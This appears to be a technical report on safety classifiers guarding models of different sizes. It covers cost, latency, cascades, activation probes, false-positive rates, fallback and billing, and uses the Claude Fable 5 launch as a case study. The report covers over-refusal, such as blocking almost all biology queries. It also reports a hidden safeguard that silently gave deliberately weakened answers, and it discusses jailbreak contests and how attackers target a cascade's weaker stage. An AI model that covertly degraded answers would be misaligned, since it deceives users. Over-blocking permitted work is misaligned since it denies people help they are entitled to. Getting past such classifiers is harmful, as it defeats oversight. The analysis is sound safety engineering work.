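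A classifier's time per token can understate the delay it adds, because a processor can score many users' replies at once. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that takes 22.2 ms to score one token of a single reply on an H100, a data-center GPU, and 23.7 ms to score one token in each of 64 replies. Dividing 23.7 ms by 64 gives 0.37 ms per token, which correctly measures the computing used because 64 users share the processor, but each user still waits 23.7 ms for a score. For a model that writes a token every 19 ms, ρ would be about 1.25, and a 512-token reply would take about 12 seconds instead of 9.6.

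The same classifier would slow a small tier even more. If the tier wrote a token every 6 ms, ρ would be about 4, and users would lose most of the speed they chose it for. The developer could score several tokens at a time, but would then have to hold back a few tokens or show them unchecked. HaloGuard's developers expect better software to reduce the 22.2 ms substantially.

The ADTGuard safeguard added about 2.3 ms per token and made complete replies about 12% slower, regardless of prompt length. The percentage slowdown for the first token depended much more on prompt length. With 2,048 prompt tokens, the first token took 228 ms instead of 203 ms, but with 128 it took 46 ms instead of 25 ms.

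### Measured delays

In their 2025 comparison of guardrails, Wang and colleagues measured how much time each one added to a complete response. On harmless prompts, most added no more than about half a second. Llama Guard and Prompt Guard added almost nothing, as did SelfDefend, which checks the prompt while the guarded model is already working. GradientCuff and GuardReasoner, which reasons before each verdict, were the slowest.

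The same classifier took longer to check replies than prompts. Checking prompts sometimes even made responses to attacks faster, because the model doesn't have to write a reply to a blocked prompt. These comparisons use the time at which each response finishes, so they understate the delay an output check causes for someone who could otherwise read the reply as the model writes it.

More recent measurements suggest that a classifier's output format can matter more than its size. Zaratiana and colleagues timed four classifiers on an A100, an older data-center GPU, with inputs of different lengths:

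| Classifier | Parameters | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 26 ms | 43 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 85 ms | 186 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 421 ms | 428 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 426 ms | 455 ms | 486 ms |

ShieldGemma is the largest of these models, but it is faster than both Qwen3Guard models because it generates a single "yes" or "no". Qwen3Guard generates a structured verdict of several tokens, and each token requires another pass through the model. Halving Qwen3Guard's size saved almost no time. GLiGuard is an encoder and generates no tokens. In batches of four, it processed 133 texts per second, compared with 8.2 for the larger Qwen3Guard.

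Hardware and software also make a large difference. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model on a newer GPU, NVIDIA's B300, and found that writing a 14-token verdict took 39 ms. That is about a tenth of the time in the table for a Qwen3Guard of the same size, although the 39 ms excludes the time to read the text. They estimate that a chip they are designing, but have not yet built, would write such a verdict in 1 ms.

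A classifier can also give its verdict first and explain it later. *Protect* (2025) describes one with a median time to verdict of 65 ms for text and 107 ms for images. The product acts on the verdict at once and stores the explanation when it arrives. This avoids waiting for the explanation, but the verdict can't benefit from reasoning written after it.

These times may be lower than users would experience on a busy service. Artificial Analysis, for example, timed classifiers on one request at a time, so its measurements leave out time spent in a queue.

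### Why the small tier pays most

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%. The classifier has to read the same text whichever tier answers, so its cost per request stays roughly fixed while the cost of the tier changes. Here are the overheads for three invented tiers, with the small tier four times cheaper than the medium one and the large tier five times dearer:

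| Tier | Cost of the model per request | Cost of the classifier | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Medium | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Small | 1 | 1 | 100% |

On the small tier, checking a request would take as much computing as answering it. A product's average overhead depends on what share of requests goes to each tier. If 70% went to the small tier, 25% to the medium and 5% to the large, the models would use an average of 2.7 units of computing per request and the classifier would use 1, an overhead of 37%. A developer who tested the classifier only with the large tier would expect an overhead of 5%.

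Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that input tokens make up the vast majority of the tokens a service processes, so a classifier that reads every prompt uses a lot of computing even when replies are short. The small tier could use a classifier that needs less computing, but the tiers would then no longer share one.

A classifier that is itself a language model also takes up memory, because it has to stay loaded on a GPU. In Wang and colleagues' test, GuardReasoner needed the most additional memory, while Prompt Guard needed almost none. A developer with many users can save memory by running one group of classifier servers for all tiers, although this does not reduce the computing for each request.

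### How a cascade reduces the cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system, with separate input and output classifiers, increased computing by 23.7%. The exchange classifier that replaced it used one and a half times as much computing, because a model the size of Haiku read replies as well as prompts.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges, because flagging only sends them to the second stage for a closer look. With c₁ and c₂ as the costs of the two stages and f as the share of traffic that reaches the second, the average cost is:

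Cost = c₁ + f × c₂

The first stage used about a third as much computing per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of computing, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Running the second stage on everything would therefore take 2.3 times as much computing as the cascade.

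Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the earlier exchange classifier. Much of it came from elsewhere. They had replaced the model behind the second stage with a newer one and improved the software, which alone reduced the cost threefold. (Multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives 6.9 rather than 5.4, so some of these figures must be approximate.)

This cascade would use 0.33 units of compute even if no traffic reached the second stage. The production system therefore replaced the first stage with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations and uses almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the new system uses about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

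The next table compares the four systems. The second column comes from their paper. The third is the second multiplied by the first system's 23.7% overhead, and the fourth assumes a tier that costs a quarter as much, so both are rough estimates.

| System | Cost relative to the first | Overhead on a medium tier | Overhead on a small tier | Serious attacks found per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
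| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 24% | 95% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 142% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 6.6% | 26% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.1 |

Anthropic estimates that the last system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. On a small tier, the exchange classifier would use more computing than the model it guards, while the probe system would add only a few percent.

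The savings did not visibly weaken protection, but the evidence on attacks is thin. Testers found five serious attacks on the earlier cascade of text classifiers in 569,000 queries, and one on the probe system in 198,000. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 attacks in 198,000 queries, so finding only one does not show that the probe system is stronger. Experts outside the main testing program also found attacks on the cascade that worked across many forbidden questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

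A weakness of a cascade is that the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 99% of forbidden exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%. If the first stage flags only 80%, the system catches 76%, and even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 80%. An attacker needs to get past only one stage, and can concentrate on the weaker classifier.

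Cascades also distribute delay unevenly. If a second-stage check held up the reply for 400 ms and 5.5% of requests needed one, the average added delay would be only 22 ms. But the check would add the full 400 ms to those requests and nothing to the rest.

### Fast checks first, slow checks later

OpenAI also runs small, fast classifiers first in areas such as biology and self-harm. These find content on the topic and pass it to Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reasons about a written policy. OpenAI tunes the classifiers to miss very little, even if they pass on many harmless exchanges.

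This differs from Anthropic's approach, where the first stage looks for attempts to get forbidden help. A topic classifier has an easier task, but the amount of computing required depends more on who uses the product. In a general chatbot, perhaps 2% of requests concern biology. In a product for biology students, nearly all of them would, and the more compute-intensive model would have to process almost every request.

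Safety reasoning can use a lot of computing even when a filter screens content first. OpenAI reports that it took up to 16% of total computing in some launches. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and uses more computing to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in actual use. The overhead may therefore be higher at launch than later.

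OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the product shows the reply without waiting for the verdict. This adds no delay and makes a slow, careful classifier practical, but the user may have read the whole reply before the verdict arrives. The product can still remove the reply or restrict what comes next. That helps against someone who needs many answers to complete a harmful project, but not much when a single answer is enough to cause harm. As a way to make tiers consistent, an asynchronous check mostly helps the developer find differences that users have already seen.

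### How a probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. These carry information about the text so far, and the model uses them to choose its next token. A probe reuses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

z = w · a + b  and  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a is the list of activations, w contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The sum z can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability p between 0 and 1.

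The probe needs little extra computing because the guarded model has already computed the activations it uses. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter model, which they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. One multiplication and one addition per activation come to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

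A single odd token can produce a high score, so the probe smooths its scores over time. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose 15 of them score −4 and one scores 8. The 8 alone would mean a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average is −3.25, which means about 4%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number per conversation.

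Harmful exchanges that begin innocently also complicate training. As with the output classifier, each token has the label of the whole exchange, so the same opening words can be labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in another. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the smoothed score. A token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. Rating the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

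Researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and reading fewer layers gave worse results. The probe did better than the earlier cascade's small first-stage text classifier and almost as well as its second-stage one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe and a text classifier worked better together than either did alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. So when the production system passes an exchange to the second stage, it adds the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

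Anthropic's 2025 study had already tested a related option, which is to retrain only the last layer of the guarded model as a classifier and reuse all the layers before it. This took about 4% as much computing as the guarded model, by an illustrative estimate, and did slightly better than a separate classifier that took 25%. The best of the probes that need very little computing took about 0.1% and performed between separate classifiers that took 2% and 9%. But the attacks in that study targeted other systems, and an attacker who targeted the probe directly might do better. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Google DeepMind reports that its own probe techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to them.

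*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) confirms that Google has added probes to its Gemini products. Manohararajah and Thangarasa write that the probe screens for misuse in cyberattacks and passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put the cost at 2% of using Flash alone. By the cascade formula, sending that much traffic to Flash should cost at least about 8%, so the two figures probably describe different settings or ways of counting.

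### The cheapest check is the least shared

A probe's weights fit only one model's activations. Another tier may have a different number of layers and activations, and even if the numbers match, the activation at a given position can represent something different. The developer therefore has to train a new probe for every tier and test it again when that tier changes. A company that uses other developers' models through an online service usually cannot see their activations, so it has to use text classifiers instead.

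Separate probes can still perform similarly. In Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, a small network reads the last layer of the guarded model and scores each token in 0.4 ms, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs 48 ms to write one. Xuan and colleagues trained a separate version for each of five models, using the same data. These are the average F1 scores:

| Guarded model | Prompts | Replies |
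|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.2 | 81.6 |

Within the Gemma family, the averages differ by about one point, even though the largest model has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The gap between families is wider on replies. The small difference within Gemma is good news for a developer whose tiers all come from one family, but classifiers with similar averages can still disagree about individual requests.

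A shared second stage can examine the exchanges it receives equally closely for every tier and clear harmless ones that one probe flags too readily, but it cannot catch forbidden exchanges that a probe fails to pass on. Suppose the large tier's probe passes on 99% of forbidden exchanges, the small tier's passes on 90%, and the shared second stage catches 95% of those it receives. The system then misses about 6% of forbidden exchanges on the large tier and 14.5% on the small one.

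The developer can avoid this by using a text classifier for the first stage too, so that the same weights classify every tier's traffic. In Anthropic's figures, the cascade of two text classifiers used eight times as much computing as the one with a probe. For the small tier in the earlier estimate, that would raise the overhead from 3.3% to 26%.

A small encoder could need more computing than the probe but less than a 4-billion-parameter classifier. GLiGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, needs roughly 0.6 billion operations per token, which is 13 times fewer than the classifier but about 1,600 times more than the probe. Reading every token once would add about 10% to the computing for a small tier with 3 billion parameters, before any second stage. Unlike a probe, the same encoder could read the text of every tier.

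## How many harmless requests are blocked, and what happens to them?

In Anthropic's published tests, classifiers blocked from less than 0.05% to 44% of ordinary traffic. The rates differ partly because Anthropic set the threshold more strictly in some tests than in others, and partly because the tests counted different things.

### Setting the threshold

A developer can begin by deciding what share of ordinary conversations it is willing to block by mistake. It then tries many thresholds on test data, discards those that block more than that, and picks from the rest the one that catches the most forbidden content. Here is an invented example:

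| Threshold | Harmless conversations blocked | Forbidden requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.02% | 75% |

A developer willing to block up to 0.1% of harmless conversations sets the classifier's threshold at 0.7 and misses 10% of forbidden requests. A developer willing to block up to 0.5% can set the threshold at 0.5 and miss only 5%, but this blocks four times as many harmless conversations.

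Sharma and colleagues' system had an input classifier and an output classifier, so they had to choose two thresholds together. They tried combinations and kept those that met three limits on refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single-turn conversations, and its refusal rate on multi-turn conversations could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the model's rate without classifiers. On the borderline prompts in OR-Bench, the refusal rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points. Of the remaining combinations, they chose the one that stopped the most jailbreak attempts.

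Cunningham and colleagues later used a stricter limit, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Such a limit holds only for the conversations used to set it. Two of their systems calibrated to that limit refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

A developer can also decide first which harmful requests the classifier must block, and accept whatever false positives result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifier also blocks some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless. An attack that gets slightly past the classifier may then get answers only to these requests. A wider margin gives more protection, but a legitimate user might make any of the requests inside it.

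### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

The table shows the rates that Sharma et al. and Cunningham et al. report for successive systems. The first two and last four systems cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the third covers only chemical weapons.

| System | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version, prototype's rules | 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
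| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | Rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations |
| Later pair of input and output classifiers | 0.073% | Production traffic refused |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Production traffic refused |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | Production traffic refused |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | Queries flagged in a shadow deployment |

Sharma and colleagues built the prototype for a contest that offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten forbidden questions. They prioritized robustness, and they call the resulting refusal rate impractical. For the improved version, they expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples.

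The last figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, when Anthropic ran the probe system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system scored real requests without acting on the results, so no users lost replies.

The 0.38 and 0.05 figures measure different things, so the drop from one to the other does not show a sevenfold improvement. The first counts conversations, which can contain several queries and so have several chances of a block, while the second counts individual queries. The first is also an increase over what the model already refused, while the second covers everything the classifier flagged, including any real attempts to get weapons help. The first figure is based on only about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points.

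Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the difference. The stricter limit on WildChat probably explains more.

### Why chemists and biologists see more blocks

The average block rate across all users is a poor guide to how often the classifiers block someone whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons classifiers blocked 1.5% of the harmless chemistry questions in MMLU, a test at roughly school and college level, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test.

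The rate for real users is closer to the lower figure. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the refusals these users would see. That increase is about nine times the 0.38 percentage points that the classifiers added across all conversations.

A small group of conversations can account for much of the average block rate. Suppose one conversation in twenty is about chemistry. At a block rate of 3.4%, those conversations would contribute 0.17 of the 0.38 percentage points, and the rate for all other conversations would be about 0.22%.

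In biology too, a request from someone doing legitimate research can look the same as a request from someone planning harm, so a more accurate classifier would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

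### Two calculations with a rate of 0.05%

Both of these examples are illustrations with invented inputs.

The first concerns rare misuse. Let p be the share of exchanges that break the policy, m the miss rate and g the false positive rate. Then:

Share of blocks that are errors = g(1 − p) / [g(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

If 100 of a million exchanges are forbidden, a classifier with a 10% miss rate blocks 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 500 harmless exchanges, so about 85% of its blocks are errors. Catching every forbidden exchange would lower that share only to 83%, because harmless exchanges far outnumber forbidden ones. If one exchange in 1,000 were forbidden and the miss rate stayed at 10%, the share would be 36%.

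A developer should therefore not treat a single block as good evidence of bad intent. In the first case, most of the people it suspended after one block would be innocent.

The second example concerns long sessions. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a mistaken block, the chance of at least one in 100 exchanges is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ = 4.9%

A coding agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls to the model has a 39% chance of at least one being blocked, assuming that blocks are independent. In practice they cluster, because flagged text stays in the conversation and is likely to cause another block on the next turn. Fewer sessions would therefore have a block, but the affected ones would have several.

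### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (attempts to train a competing model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model sooner, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

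This figure counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together, and converting it into a rate per request requires knowing how long the sessions were. A 5% rate per session could mean 0.05% per exchange in sessions of 100 exchanges, or 0.5% in sessions of 10.

It also hides large differences between subjects. Anthropic said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8, and in August it wrote that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. Independent testers saw this immediately. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, and the rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

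Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### The safeguard that users could not see

The angriest complaints concerned a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic had described only in the model's 319-page system card. When Fable 5 received a request about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, it gave a deliberately weakened answer with no notice to the user.

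Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), the effect would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. Large AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower that share, but the affected researchers would still have far more than 0.03% of their requests affected.

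Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and described Anthropic as anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same research, which would widen its lead.

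Anthropic apologized within about a day and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for first making the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could have a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

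A company spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. But users could not see or report the invisible version's mistakes, so only Anthropic could have checked whether it made few of them. A researcher who got a weak answer would also have had no reason to try another model. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

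### Later changes in the false positive rate

On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic restored it on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

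The protection gained was limited because, in Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstrated in the report.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It had asked experts to comment, then retrained the classifier on a new constitution that describes harmless uses in detail. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now reach Fable 5 far more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

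When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it also announced a reduction in cybersecurity blocks. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, its coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which it did not allow Fable 5 to do, so some requests now get through because they are permitted rather than because the classifier judges them more accurately.

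Both figures are relative, and Anthropic did not publish the rates behind them. If the first classifier blocked 95 of every 100 biology questions, an 85% reduction would still leave about 14 blocked. The reductions address a commercial problem. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the classifiers' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

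### What can follow a block

The simplest response to a block is a refusal message. Anthropic uses one, for example, when someone asks a model to write out its internal reasoning, because Anthropic does not want any other model to answer that request either.

The product can also ask the user to rephrase. If a user of Anthropic's apps turns off automatic model switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. The user can then edit the message and try again, or send it unchanged to a less capable model. Editing helps because the flagged text otherwise stays in the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that refusals will continue until they remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history.

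Sometimes material other than the user's message triggers the classifiers, so rephrasing the message doesn't help. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A student who uploads a textbook could trigger a fallback because of a chapter unrelated to their question.

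Fallback lets the user keep working, at the price of a weaker model. For developers who use Anthropic's models through its API, the interface that lets their programs send requests, it works like this:

1. The classifier declines the request. The API returns a normal response, not an error, with a refusal code and usually a category. The categories are cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, reasoning extraction and general harms.
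2. If the developer has turned on fallback, the API sends the same request to another model. The developer can let Anthropic choose the model by category or name up to three, which the API tries in order.
3. The response names the model that answered and marks the point where it took over. In the apps, the user sees a notice and a label on the reply.
4. For about an hour, the API sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model. This avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably block again. In the apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back.

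Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes these steps. The apps switch models by default, but the API does not, so a developer who has not configured fallback gets only the refusal. Haiku 5.5 lacks built-in fallback, so developers have to set up the retry in their own software.

Fallback can also fail. The second model has its own safeguards and may refuse too. If that model is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit, the API returns the first model's refusal along with the name of a model to try later.

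A classifier can also block a reply partway through. If the product is streaming the reply, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so a single answer can come from two models. Otherwise, the API discards the partial reply and the fallback model starts again.

### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that its classifiers blocked before the model had written anything. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, describe this rule as applying to every category. By September it depended on the category:

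| When the block happens | Category | Charge for the blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | Cybersecurity, general harms or none given | None |
| Before any output | Biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction | Normal rate |
| During the reply | Any | Normal rate for the input and the output so far |

At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a biology request with 50,000 tokens of new input would cost $0.50 even if the user got no answer from Fable 5. The fallback model's answer costs extra, at that model's own price.

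Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to make large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards more expensive, and because it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. It uses "false positive" to mean a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. Professional virology is within that scope, so a virologist with a legitimate question pays for a refusal that Anthropic does not count as a mistake.

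Switching models during a long conversation also adds a cost, because the fallback model has no cache of the earlier turns. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 to 2 times the basic input price to create a cache, and a tenth of the basic price to read one. Switching during a 100,000-token conversation would therefore cost as much as at least 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if the conversation were already cached. Anthropic credits the difference, automatically with the built-in fallback, but gives no credit for refusals by Haiku 5.5.

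### What fallback does to repeatable results

A developer who tests a product wants the same model to answer the same request each time. With fallback, Opus may answer a request sent to Fable 5, so the developer has to check which model replied.

Blocked requests can have a very large effect on test scores. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. The first score mixes two models and the second mostly reflects how often the classifier blocked a question, so neither measures what Fable 5 itself can do in science.

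On Vals AI's overall index, the same choice changed the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A developer building a product for biologists would badly underestimate the effect of fallback by looking only at the overall score.

Developers can limit the problem by recording which model answered each request. Bricken and colleagues recommend getting this from the usage record, which lists every attempt, because other signals can be missing. At launch, for example, a streamed reply had no marker if a classifier blocked it before the first word. A turn that goes straight to the fallback model still has none, because no classifier blocks anything on that turn.

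Monitoring software can also overlook refusals, since the API reports them as successful responses. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to investigate when refusals outnumber fallback answers. The difference is the number of requests that ended without an answer, perhaps because one part of the program, such as a retry button, sends requests without fallback turned on. When an AI agent divides work among several model calls, each call needs its own fallback setting, and after a block only the affected part of the job moves to the weaker model.

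Naming a specific fallback model prevents Anthropic's recommendations from changing which model answers, and turning fallback off shows exactly which requests the classifier blocks. Anthropic can still change the classifier under either setting. Between June and late August, it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5, replaced the biology one, and changed the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, all without changing the model's name.

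## Can a classifier replace each model's own refusals?

A classifier can replace trained refusals when the rule is easy to state and an occasional miss does little harm. For the most dangerous requests, a developer needs both, because trained refusals stop many that classifiers miss.

### The case for moving refusals out of the model

The main advantage of a shared classifier is that the developer has only one policy to edit. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier within weeks without changing the model. To change trained refusals, a developer has to repeat part of the post-training for every tier and then check that nothing else about the tier has changed.

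If a classifier reads its policy at run time, a developer can change the policy in minutes. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that stops programmers from sending passwords, personal data or company secrets to a coding assistant. Its policy is a text file of 106 lines. Revising the first draft into the final version took about 15 minutes and added ten lines. On 927 test prompts, the filter stopped 96.5% of those it should have stopped and 3.0% of harmless ones. The same file worked less well with three other language models, which stopped between 64.1% and 89.7% of the forbidden prompts. A developer who changes the model behind the classifier therefore has to test the policy again.

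Classifier decisions are also easier to log and audit. PolicyGuard returns a decision and the categories that apply, so a developer can count how often each rule leads to a block. A trained refusal is just text, so the developer needs another model to recognize it and guess the reason.

Retraining may also fix less than the developer hopes. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to refuse attacks that had succeeded against it, but the refusals did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as code instead of ordinary text. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes external filters as modular and easy to update, but adds that fixed categories and limited training data leave gaps in their coverage.

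The boldest version of the idea is to train every tier to be permissive and let a strict classifier do the refusing. This would fix what a classifier alone cannot, the harmless requests that an overcautious tier turns away. Take the two invented tiers from before, with a classifier that misses 10% of forbidden requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Suppose that after retraining, both tiers answer 95% of forbidden requests and refuse only 0.2% of harmless ones:

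| | Small tier | Large tier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests rejected, original tiers | 8.46% | 2.49% |
| Harmless requests rejected, permissive tiers | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmful replies, original tiers | 3% | 1% |
| Harmful replies, permissive tiers | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The permissive tiers behave identically and reject far fewer harmless requests, but the large tier now gives more than nine times as many harmful replies. To get back to 1%, the developer would need a classifier that misses about 1% of forbidden requests instead of 10%.

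Anthropic already does something like this in a few areas. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but safeguards block some tasks in Fable 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 does, so those blocks cannot come from trained refusals.

### What the 2025 component comparison measured

Sharma and colleagues compared the layers directly, using a random tenth of the prompts from their jailbreak contest. They counted an attack as successful if the reply had at least half as much relevant detail as a reply from a model without safety training.

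| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Few attacks worked even on a model without safety training, because many contestants had changed the questions so much that the model's answers no longer contained the information they wanted. Safety training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that did work, and the input classifier then stopped six in seven of the rest.

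In a separate test on chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues used only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. Of these, 86% also worked on the safety-trained model, but less than 5% worked when it had classifiers added.

These results make trained refusals look almost useless, but they come from people and programs trying hard to get past them. They say little about someone who simply asks for something forbidden, which is where trained refusals work best. The classifiers in the contest were also the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. (The improved version did better on the same prompts with far fewer false positives, but nobody had designed those prompts to defeat it.)

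The table also has no row for a model without safety training behind both classifiers, which is the result that matters most for replacing refusals. The other rows give a rough range. Suppose the model without safety training answers everything the trained one does, plus another 2% of the attacks. The success rate would stay at 0.5% if the classifiers caught all of those extra attacks and rise to 2.5% if they caught none.

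### Classifiers in front of models that mostly comply

Two published tests in this group come close to supplying the missing row by putting classifiers in front of models with weak refusals, but none supplies it exactly.

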